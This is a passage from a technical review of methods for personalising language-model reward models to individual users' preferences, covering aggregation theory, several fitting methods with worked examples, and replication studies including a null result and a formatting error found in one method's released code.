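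Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the ranking has to detect. Their proof assumes that people answer independently each time, and few datasets come close to eight repeats. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes per user.

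Response times could replace repeated choices from the same person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that one timed choice per anonymous person is enough to recover the average preference if decisions follow the drift-diffusion model and everyone is equally cautious. The paper tests this on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, but not on judgements of chatbot responses.

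### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the single shared model and the anonymous data, and changes only how training scores the model's mistakes. It first shows that standard training gives less weight to people with strong preferences. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model learns a weighted average of individual tastes, and a person's weight depends on how variable their choices are. Someone who typically chooses their favourite 73% of the time gets about four times the weight of someone who does so 95% of the time.

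Standard training rewards the model for matching the share of raters who choose each response. The sign estimator instead counts only whether the model ranks the chosen response higher. With enough data, this method makes the model agree with the majority on as many comparisons as a single ranking allows.

Ranking responses by majority choice gives the same order as ranking them by average reward if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for any group whose rewards differ from the average in one direction, equally many people differ by the same amount in the other. If responses A and B have the same average reward, these differences cancel out and choices split 50/50. If A has the higher average, it gets more than half of the choices.

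The example with responses a, b and c meets this condition, because two equally common groups always lie at equal distances on either side of their average. The sign estimator would rank b first, as the average does, however often c appears. But it wouldn't help with the summaries, where preferences aren't symmetric and the majority chooses medium over each alternative. It also wouldn't help the students who need the Pell Grant.

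Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other. Standard training produced a reward direction 63° away from the population's true average, where 0° would be perfect and 90° unrelated. The sign estimator reduced this to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the average fell from about 13% to under 8%. The preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry, although a language model's guesses may vary less than real people's preferences.

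*The Sign Estimator* also tests sorting the simulated people into groups and fitting a reward model to each. Two groups worked better than standard training, but results got worse with three or five, and the sign estimator did best. The version presented at ICML 2026 reports that the estimator makes better predictions than the standard method on real human feedback.

### The most that knowing the user can add

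Even a perfect shared model has to give people with opposite tastes the same response. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe this as a game in which a player picks one of two responses and scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers A. A player who doesn't know the user should always pick the more popular response. A player who does know should pick the one that this user is more likely to prefer. The second player does at least as well:

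average of max(z, 1 − z) ≥ max(average z, 1 − average z)

The most we can gain from knowing the user is the difference between the two sides. In both populations from the retest example, everyone chooses their favourite 80% of the time. If half favour A and half favour B, satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a difference of 0.3. If everyone favours A, the difference is zero.

Personalising helps only when some users usually prefer one response and others usually prefer the other. Users can disagree persistently without meeting this condition. Suppose half of them prefer A 60% of the time and the other half always prefer it. Their persistent disagreement, τ, is 0.16, just above the threshold for personalising under the rule in Saravanan and colleagues' simulation. Yet A is the best response for everyone, so personalising would bring no gain.

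The inequality counts every satisfied user equally, however strong their preference, and covers only two responses. A developer might find a third response that suits everyone, such as a condolence that asks whether the person would find comfort in their faith.

### The case against aggregation

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop relying on pooled preferences. The argument has five main steps:

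1. People differ in what helps them. Some want a short definition and others a detailed explanation, without either group being wrong about quality.
2. No way of combining these preferences is neutral. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule for ranking options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.
3. Current pooling favours the majority among a few thousand raters, who are disproportionately Western and educated. If 60% of raters like direct answers, the 40% who want caveats get a model that doesn't suit them.
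4. Personalising helps the minority without making the majority worse off, and is now technically feasible.
5. Limits that are the same for everyone can keep the risks manageable.

The third step is stronger than one 60/40 split suggests. If people's tastes in directness, length and formality were independent and each split 60/40, only 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. The second step proves less than it seems. Gârbacea acknowledges that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models and uses it as motivation. The theorem concerns rankings, and Echenique and colleagues note that rewards can be averaged if people's strengths of preference are comparable. Some methods can also be much fairer than others, even if none is neutral.

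Better aggregation may therefore be enough in many cases. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a shared model that reflects groups in proportion to their size. Chidambaram and colleagues propose one that minimises the largest regret of any group, meaning how much worse the shared model is for that group than the best alternative. A shared model can also follow a request for more caveats. But when users are evenly split between answers A and B and haven't said which they want, a shared model satisfies them half the time on average, whether it always picks A, always picks B or alternates. Gârbacea adds that general satisfaction with today's models is weak evidence that they are good enough, since users have no personalised version to compare them with.

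Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single model may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Regulators may also find it harder to audit a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea accepts the need for common standards and would personalise mainly style and level of detail, so this objection limits the scope of the proposal but does not refute it.

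The fourth step is the most doubtful, because a developer has to estimate each person's preferences from limited data. Suppose a model gives each user the response they chose on one earlier occasion. In the evenly divided population, this raises satisfaction from 50% to 68%, short of the possible 80%. In the population where everyone favours A, it lowers satisfaction from 80% to 68%, because the model treats every chance choice of B as a lasting taste. If the model instead uses the majority of three earlier answers, satisfaction is 74% in both populations, still below the 80% that the shared model achieves when everyone favours A. Barreto and colleagues conclude more generally that when users agree, a reward model that can tell them apart may need more data to be as accurate as one that cannot.

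Gârbacea responds that unstable preferences call for more sophisticated modelling, since some tastes, such as communication style, are steadier than others. A model could rely on the shared ranking until it has enough evidence about a user. But to know how much evidence is enough, the developer needs to know how much people really differ. Measuring that requires repeated questions or some other information that ordinary preference data lack.

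## How a model is fitted to one person

One person's choices are far too few to train a separate reward model, so the main methods for personalising a model learn most of it from everyone's choices and fit only a small part to each person. They differ in what that part is and in how a new user gets one:

| Approach | Stored for each user | Fitting a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tokens | A short sequence of artificial tokens | Generic tokens until the next round of training |
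| Latent-variable inference | A position in a shared space of tastes, with a margin of error | One pass of the user's choices through a shared network |
| Shared features, personal weights | One weight for each feature | Logistic regression on the user's choices |
| Inferred text | A written description, often with sample choices | A language model reads the choices and writes the description |

All of these methods need data that record which choices came from the same person.

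### Learned tokens

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-DPO, a version of DPO that takes account of who made each choice. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO puts extra tokens for each rater in front of the prompt, and the numbers for these tokens come from training instead of from the model's vocabulary. If the rater has written a description of what they want, P-DPO adds that to the input too. In the first experiment, which used the model GPT-J, each rater had ten extra tokens, or about 41,000 numbers.

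A rater's tokens are the sum of a generic set that everyone shares and an offset that belongs to that rater alone. Training uses each preference pair twice, once with the rater's own tokens and once with the generic ones:

loss = −α · log σ(gap with the rater's tokens) − (1 − α) · log σ(gap with the generic tokens)

The gap is the difference between the rewards that DPO assigns to the chosen and rejected responses, and σ is the logistic function. If one rater chooses the secular condolence and another the religious one, their choices push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out when it uses the generic tokens. With the raters' own tokens, each choice can change a different offset, so the model can learn both tastes.

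The weight α divides the training between known raters and a generic user. With α at 1, the model would get no practice with a user it doesn't know, and with α at 0, the offsets would never change and the method would amount to ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. Neither the generic term nor any other part of the formula penalises large offsets, so a few careless answers could move a rater's tokens far from the generic ones.

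One version of P-DPO stores far less per person. It learns a set of shared token sequences, such as 10 or 100, and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them, so only the weights differ between raters.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using ten raters whose choices they had replaced with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, as the researchers had predicted, even though the training data contained none. If someone chooses the shorter summary every time, no finite reward gap fits their choices perfectly, and the shortest possible summary is an empty one. A real person who likes short summaries presumably wants some words in them, so the experiment illustrates how far a model can extrapolate from a perfectly consistent taste.

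P-DPO's main weakness is with new users, who get only the generic tokens and any description they have written. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PAL* using the same kind of simulated length preferences. P-DPO predicted 91% of choices by raters in the training data but only 55% of choices by new people, the same as ordinary DPO.

The paper that introduced PAL reports that the method reached 92% for new people in a simulation. PAL treats each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so fitting a newcomer means estimating only one weight per prototype. In one version, a prototype is a point in a space of possible responses, and a response's reward depends on how close it is to the person's ideal point. Before a newcomer has chosen anything, PAL can start from the average of existing users. The comparison with P-DPO somewhat favours PAL, because PAL received ten choices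 from each new person and P-DPO received none. PAL also had two prototypes, which matches the number of groups in the simulation.

### A network that infers tastes

Another approach is to train a single network to do the fitting for everybody. In *variational preference learning*, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, a network called an encoder reads several preference pairs from one person. It outputs a normal distribution over a list of numbers, z, that stands for the person's tastes. The reward model then takes both the response and z as input. Training repeatedly picks a rater, passes some of their choices through the encoder, and adjusts both networks to increase:

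average log-probability of the rater's choices, given z − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior)

The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a prior, the distribution assumed for someone about whom nothing is known. This divergence grows as the two distributions move apart, so the encoder learns to move away from the prior only when a person's choices improve the predictions enough to outweigh the increase. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder once on the user's choices and stores the resulting distribution, with no further training.

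Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards could differ greatly in scale between users, because choices reveal only differences in reward. This makes it harder to train a single language model to serve everyone. To address this, they treated each comparison as a classification problem, which keeps the rewards within fixed bounds.

The penalty can also have too strong an effect. With few choices per person, the encoder may give almost everyone the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report a related problem in which the encoder's output hardly changed when they gave it more of a new user's choices.

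Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, try to correct this by using more information from other users. Their method works in four steps:

1. The encoder converts each of a person's choices separately into a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance.
2. A formula combines these into one distribution for the person, giving more weight to choices with a small variance.
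3. The method compares this distribution with a set of shared ones, called preference bases, each of which has its own reward function. The closer a basis is to the person, the more weight it gets.
4. The personal reward is the weighted average of the bases' rewards.

The prior is a mixture of the bases, so the training penalty pulls the estimate of each person's taste towards tastes that are common in the population rather than towards an arbitrary central point.

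The second step works like combining two measurements of different precision. Suppose one choice gives an estimate for one dimension of taste with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and another gives an estimate for the same dimension with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The combined estimate has a mean of 1.6, closer to the more precise estimate, and a variance of 0.8.

The combined variance doesn't depend on whether the choices agree. Two choices that each have a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, whether their means are 2 and 2 or 2 and −2. Someone who reverses their answer could therefore appear as well understood as someone who repeats it. The encoder can learn that some kinds of choice are less informative, but it processes each choice separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between them.

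Training also makes predictions more cautious when the bases disagree:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( mean gap / √(1 + π · variance of the gap / 8) )

If a person's weight is split equally between two bases, and these put the reward gap at 3 and −1, the mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4. The formula then lowers the predicted chance of choosing A from 73% to 65%. Lowering it makes sense if the equal split reflects ignorance about the person, but the formula would lower it by the same amount for someone who is known to care equally about both.

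The practical advantage of an encoder is speed. Lee and colleagues report that, once the language model has processed the user's choices, their method finds the weights in 0.6 milliseconds. Methods that run an optimisation for each user took 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, the total would be ten minutes, compared with about 23 to 32 hours.

### Shared features with personal weights

Three research groups arrived at the same simple design at around the same time. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call it PReF. It is a low-rank model like those described earlier. A network scores each response on shared features, φ, and each user has their own weights, w:

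r(x, y, u) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + …

Training finds the features and weights together by making all the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, so nobody has to choose the features in advance.

In LoRe, the network can be very small. Bose and colleagues take an existing reward model, which represents each response by 4,096 numbers, and learn only a linear formula that converts these numbers into a few features. Their loss averages over each rater's choices before summing across raters, so someone who made 100 choices counts no more than someone who made five. Barreto and colleagues instead replace the final layer of a small language model, Gemma 2B, with one output per feature, then train the model.

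To add a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that user's weights. Since the user's choice depends on a weighted sum of feature differences between the two responses, this is ordinary logistic regression. The calculation is quick and can't get stuck at a false optimum.

Learning the features is harder. The model multiplies the features by the weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that the outcome varied considerably with the starting values of both. To choose better starting values, they arrange the training data in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, then use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the few patterns that best summarise the table. This should work best when many raters judge the same pairs, as in parts of Community Alignment. In PRISM, almost the whole table would be empty because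 participants wrote their own prompts.

A personal reward model only scores responses, so the developer still needs a way to change what the user sees. One way is to generate several responses and show the one with the highest personal reward. Other methods steer the language model as it writes, using any weighted sum of features supplied at the time. One reason to keep the formula linear is that these methods can then use a new user's weights without retraining the language model.

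### How a penalty trades noise against individuality

Suppose a reward-feature model has two features, which happen to measure warmth and detail. The average person gives each a weight of 1. A new user makes six choices. Five are between responses that differ only by one unit of warmth, and the user picks the cooler response four times. The sixth is between responses that differ by one unit of detail, and the user picks the less detailed one.

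Plain logistic regression gives warmth a weight of −1.39, because that weight predicts an 80% chance of choosing the cooler response. For detail, a more negative weight always fits the single choice better, so the estimate heads towards minus infinity. One click, possibly a mistake, would make the model penalise detail more than any other feature.

A penalty prevents this. Instead of only making the choices probable, the developer minimises:

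−(log-probability of the user's choices) + (λ/2) · (sum of squared distances from the population's weights)

A larger λ pulls the user's weights more strongly towards the population's, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage:

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Weight on warmth (five choices) | Weight on detail (one choice) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | No finite value |
| 0.25 | −0.88 | −0.51 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
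| 4 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Population | 1 | 1 |

With λ at 1, the model predicts that this user likes cooler responses, for which there is some evidence, but still predicts that they like detail. The penalty has most effect where the choices give least information. If the user had made 50 choices about warmth and picked the cooler response in 40 of them, the weight would be −1.14, not far from the −1.39 it would be without the penalty.

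The penalty helps if the user's choice about detail was a slip, because it keeps the model from learning a preference they don't have. If they really do dislike detail, the model will keep giving them too much until they have made more choices. A strong penalty makes the model treat unusual people as if they were typical, but weakening it makes the model fit more noise.

The right penalty strength, λ, depends on how much people's tastes really differ. A penalty of λ is equivalent to assuming that people's weights follow a normal distribution around the population average with a variance of 1/λ. So λ should be small when tastes vary widely, and large enough to turn the method into a pooled model when everyone has the same tastes. A developer can try several values on existing raters and keep the one that best predicts choices left out of the fitting.

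The penalty's effect also depends on the values it pulls the weights towards. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero, the value that represents indifference. In the example, with λ at 1, that would give detail a weight of −0.40 instead of 0.40. The predicted dislike of detail would be weaker than without a penalty, but the model would still rank the less detailed response first at any value of λ. The developer can make the same penalty pull towards the population average by storing each user's weights as differences from it.

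LoRe's rule that weights must be non-negative and add up to 1 also prevents infinite weights, but it doesn't favour typical ones. After a single choice, the best-fitting weights are 1 for the feature that most favours the chosen response and 0 for all the others. LoRe would therefore treat a new user's preferences as extreme at first, and as more moderate only as the user made further choices.

Better questions can reduce the need for a penalty. After each answer, PReF finds the direction in feature space where the person's weights are still most uncertain, and generates two responses that differ mainly in that direction. In the example, the next question would be about detail. Shenfeld and colleagues say 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a person's weights.

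### More raters or more choices from each

The features have to suit people who weren't in the training data, which raises the question of how to spend a limited budget for collecting choices. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps to answer it. It limits how far a given model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population, where the loss measures prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1. With m raters who make n choices each, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

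difference ≤ [ g + √( g² + 18 · g · m · (W/n + B) ) ] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance of the loss within a rater's choices, averaged over raters. B is the variance between raters in their average loss, which is high if the model predicts some people much better than others. Only W is divided by n. Extra choices from the same raters therefore reduce the first source of error but not the second, while extra raters reduce both. If W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound gives these limits:

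| Raters | Choices from each | Total choices | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

With 100 raters, even unlimited choices barely improve on ten each. With more raters, the limit falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

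An upper bound that stays above zero doesn't prove that any error remains. Error can remain here, though, because asking the same raters more questions gives no information about anyone else. If 100 raters happen to be more secular than the population, more questions only give a more exact picture of those 100 people. A second version of the bound covers the model that best fits the training data, rather than one fixed in advance. It has the same form, with an extra allowance for how flexible the model is.

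For a fixed number of choices, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different rater. But one choice per rater is not enough to both fit a person's weights and test them. To apply the bound to the whole process of personalisation, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting a user's weights as part of the model, which requires additional choices from each person. If fitting takes ten choices, every rater has to make at least 11.

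W includes both noise and differences between questions, because a model may predict the same person well on condolences and badly on tax advice. Adding raters or choices does not separate the two. Without further assumptions, separating them requires repeating questions, which draws on the same budget as adding raters.

### Tests on users whose tastes have no noise

Barreto and colleagues tested the reward-feature model on synthetic users. They defined 13 features of a response that software can calculate exactly, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 8,192 possible users. A user scores each of two responses by adding up the features they like and subtracting the ones they dislike, and always chooses the one with the higher score.

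The model was not given these 13 features and had to learn its own from synthetic raters' choices on about 61,000 training examples. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 users who were not in the training data, using ten choices from each, and predicted their choices on a separate test set. A version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of these choices correctly. Accuracy rose with the number of training raters, which is consistent with the bound. The model adapted well with 30 choices per user, and further choices helped only slightly.

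The same experiment offers evidence that rater identities matter while the features are learned. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary pooled reward model, trained on everyone's choices without distinguishing the raters, and refitted its final layer to each user's ten choices. This did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged, apparently because its training had produced features that could not describe how raters differed.

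Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at about chance when given the ten choices in the prompt. This is weak evidence against personalising through text, because both models date from 2024 and a preference for certain adverbs is much harder to guess than a preference for warmth or brevity.

The 70% figure is also a poor guide to how well the method would work for real people, because the users were designed to have noiseless tastes. Each would make the same choice every time they saw the same pair, so a perfect model could score 100%. The errors come entirely from imperfect features and from having only ten choices to learn from. Suppose real users had the same tastes but departed from them at random 20% of the time. A model that was right about a user's taste on 70% of pairs would predict only 62% of their recorded choices (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Its accuracy would be lower still, because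 about two of the ten choices used for fitting would go against the user's taste.

To get closer to human tastes, Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as users, eight in one test and ten in another. They held out one at a time and fitted the weights to 50 of its choices. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. These "users" were trained on human judgements, but they were as free of noise as the others because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. They also removed the examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, so the test contained more disagreement than ordinary data would.

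### Descriptions inferred from past choices

Instead of numbers, a method can store a description of the user in words. SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, is designed for people who have made about 5 to 15 choices. It sets some of these choices aside for checking and then works in three steps:

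1. A language model looks at past pairs, guesses which response the user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times with different subsets of the choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the choices set aside.
2. A language model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user, called a persona.
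3. With the persona as context, the method looks for the past choices that are most useful as examples, again by testing ten sets on the choices set aside.

The result is a text that contains the persona and the examples. A language model reads it before judging which of two new responses the user would prefer. No parameters change, and the same text can be used with other language models.

The checking step is meant to stop the model from inventing reasons for a choice, but it is unreliable with so few choices. Picking the best of many explanations will always make some noise look like taste. Suppose a user answered at random and the method had five choices to check against. If the ten sets of explanations made independent predictions, there would be an 87% chance that at least one set predicted four or more of the five choices correctly. The method would then write a persona for someone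 who has no preferences. The actual chance is probably lower, because the ten sets are unlikely to be fully independent.

An explanation can also be wrong when its predictions are right. If the secular condolence was also the shorter one, "prefers secular language" and "prefers short replies" predict the same choice. Methods that store weights also have this problem, but a penalty on the weights can split the weight between the two features, whereas a written persona tends to include only one reason.

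Users can read and correct a persona, but it may not be accurate or specific. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the personas, 56% matched the participant they described. But 46–47% matched a different participant picked at random, so many personas must have been general enough to fit a large share of people.

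A fixed persona also does not change with context, though someone may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model write a new description for every question. The model is a generative reward model, meaning that it writes out an evaluation before giving a score. It uses the user's past choices and any stated wishes to describe what the user probably wants in the present situation, then lists weighted criteria and scores each response against them.

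Training has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers have filtered out unsuitable ones. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. The model gets 1 point if it scores the chosen response above the rejected one, and up to half a point if another language model judges that its criteria cover the user's stated wishes. The second part of the reward discourages the model from reaching the right verdict for reasons unrelated to the user. In the third stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increases and the reward depends only on the verdict.

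P-GenRM also uses the histories of similar users. Before deployment, the researchers sort users' inferred preferences into 50 clusters. To score a response, the model writes several evaluations based on the user's own history and several more based on the histories of the most similar people in the same cluster. It averages the scores in each group and adds the two averages. This is a form of shrinkage towards people like the user instead of the whole population. But the two averages count equally however many choices the user has made, whereas a penalty has less influence as evidence accumulates. Similar users' histories are a poor substitute for the user's own. When Zhang and colleagues relied on them alone, accuracy on PRISM fell from 65% to 58%.

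Averaging several evaluations reduces the noise from variation in what the model writes on each attempt, but not the noise in the user's answers. If the user once clicked on the wrong condolence message, all the evaluations based on their history may draw on that mistake, and averaging 16 of them won't correct it.

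## Whether knowing the rater improves prediction

Methods for fitting a model to one person often do well on simulated users. In the most carefully controlled test so far on real raters, adding personal terms to a pooled model did not improve its accuracy. Other tests report gains, but most also changed the model or its training, or gave the model needs that people had stated rather than tastes inferred from their choices.

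### What to compare a personal term with

A personalised model can predict someone's unseen choices well without having learned anything about that person. Training on a dataset teaches a model what its raters like in general, so the trained model will often beat the ready-made reward model it started from, even if all the raters are alike. Three comparisons answer different questions:

| A model with the person's own term beats | What this shows |
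|---|---|
| The reward model before training | Training helped, perhaps only by teaching the model what these raters generally like |
| A pooled model trained on the same choices | Personalising improves prediction |
| The same model with another person's term | The term contains something specific to this person |

A term fitted to a person can predict their choices better than a stranger's term does, yet worse than the pooled model. Suppose 90% of people favour response A, 10% favour B, and everyone chooses their favourite 80% of the time. One earlier answer from the same person predicts their next choice 68% of the time, compared with 62% for a stranger's answer, so the person's own answer carries some information about their individual taste. But always predicting A is right 74% of the time, because single answers vary more from noise than from differences in taste.

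The test choices should also come from prompts outside the training data. When a rater picks one response out of four, that choice produces three preference pairs with the same winner. If one of these pairs is in the training data and another is in the test set, the model can score well just by memorising the winner.

There is also a limit to how much personalising can improve prediction. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the room for improvement as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's own answers. In the three-day retest, ChatGPT users repeated 68% of their choices, which gives a rough idea of the upper limit. At that rate, even a perfect model of each person would predict only between 68% and 80% of their choices. The limit is 80% if every choice is equally noisy, and 68% if some are completely settled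 and the rest are coin flips. Nobody has measured this rate for PRISM or Community Alignment, but if a pooled model scores 65% on them, personalising could probably add far less than 35 points.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues compare personal and shared terms directly with a method called Reward Basis Decomposition. Like LoRe, it gives each user weights on shared features, but it splits those weights into two parts:

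user's weights = population term + per-user term

The population term is the same for everyone. Training penalises it separately from the per-user terms, so the researchers can shrink the per-user terms without shrinking the population term. Setting all the per-user terms to zero after training leaves a pooled model with the same features, so any change in accuracy must come from those terms.

For the main test, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 Community Alignment raters who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median rater had 225 pairs, but these came from only about 75 separate choices, because the dataset records only a rater's favourite response. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that the order of the other responses is therefore unknown. The researchers represented each response by 4,096 numbers from the Skywork reward model, without changing the model.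 They set aside 20% of conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for the final test.

Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of the test pairs, and the full personalised model predicted about 67%. Removing the per-user terms barely changed accuracy. The average difference across feature counts and repeated runs was −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the minus sign means that the terms slightly helped or slightly hurt.) If the personalised model had been compared only with Skywork, the gain of three percentage points would have seemed to come from personalisation.

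They also checked whether the penalty was suppressing real individual differences. Removing it from the per-user terms gave a difference of −0.0012 ± 0.0024, again indistinguishable from zero. This check isn't conclusive, because training stops when results on the tuning data level off, and stopping then can also keep the terms small. Limiting the analysis to the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either.

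Next, they fitted the model to 140 raters, froze the features and the population term, and estimated a per-user term for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from each new user | Population term only | With the user's own term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

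Adapting to the user never helped. With five or ten pairs, the personal term seems to have fitted noise, although the differences are not much larger than their margins of error. The population term worked as well for these 60 new users as for the people whose choices it was trained on, and it beat Skywork by 2.9 points.

PRISM gave a similar result with much less data, with about 15 test pairs per person across 1,029 people. In both datasets, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than another person's.

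### Planted tastes

This null result could mean that the method can't find individual tastes even when they exist, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data in which they had planted some.

They first created 60 synthetic users who liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All the users judged the same pool of responses, and at least two users disagreed on 37% of distinct pairs. One shared direction predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

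The other test used the real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers picked one direction in the space of 4,096 numbers, removed the real preference along it, and divided people into two groups. They then shifted the pairs so that one group consistently preferred responses further along the direction and the other preferred those less far along it. Accuracy rose from 54% with no planted signal to 83% with the weakest signal they planted, using only 15 pairs per person.

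This shows that 15 pairs can be enough to recover a strong, simple taste. It doesn't show how weak a taste the method could detect, because the weakest signal tested had already reached the ceiling of 83%, as did one eight times as strong. Even the weakest signal was large, at half the typical distance between two responses, all along one direction. If real differences between responses were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one dimension would be about a thirtieth the size of that signal.

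Real tastes may also differ on only a few pairs. Suppose two equally large groups disagree on one pair in ten, and people choose their favourite 80% of the time. Fifteen pairs would then include only one or two that reveal a person's group, whereas every pair in the planted test did. Even a model that knew each person's group would gain only three points of accuracy overall, because its accuracy would rise from 50% to 80% on just a tenth of the pairs.

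### The formatting error in LoRe

The null result conflicts with Bose and colleagues' 2025 results for LoRe. They reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. LoRe did equally well on people in the training data and on new people, with an average of fewer than four examples from each person.

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found an error in how it prepared the text. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the model with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The test data had the same error, so testing on unseen choices didn't reveal it.

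Held-out accuracy was about 98% with the error. It fell to about 59%, no better than the ready-made reward model, after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way. They also corrected a second mistake, where the code had used an internal part of Skywork instead of the part that produces its scores.

Bose and colleagues published 71.0%, not 98%, so the correction doesn't show exactly how much of their figure was real. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers' results to the formatting error, citing private correspondence with LoRe's creators. The equal accuracy on old and new users fits this explanation, since the brackets reveal the answer for every user. But a pooled model should have been able to use the brackets too, and the published pooled result was only 62.5%, so the original experiment may have differed in other ways.

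Even with the formatting corrected, LoRe correctly predicted only 61% of the test pairs in the Community Alignment data, three points below Skywork. It predicted 99.5% of its training pairs, so it had memorised individual choices that didn't generalise.

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on 40 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. LoRe beat the pooled model by 5.6 points when each training user supplied 100 examples, but by only 2.8 points when each supplied 150. Because the gap narrowed with more data, part of LoRe's lead at 100 examples may have come from learning general preferences more efficiently. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat this test.

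### Gains on PersonalRewardBench

The most widely used test of personalised reward models on real choices is PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues built from PRISM and the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena. They selected the data in three steps:

1. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed questions on which reasonable users would be unlikely to disagree about the answer. It matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
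3. Five language models judged each remaining pair, and the researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed.

For PRISM, they also removed pairs with nearly equal ratings. The filtering left 723 PRISM users and 131 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. It should favour personalisation, because it removes the pairs that a general notion of quality would settle. It probably also raises the share of pairs in which people found it hard to choose, which makes their answers noisier. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much personalising would help with ordinary questions.

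The models in this table all have 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 68.3% | 64.3% | Ryan and colleagues |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% | Ryan and colleagues |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% | Ryan and colleagues |
| Pooled, with written personas | 67.3% | 63.1% | Ryan and colleagues |
| Pooled, with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% | Ryan and colleagues |
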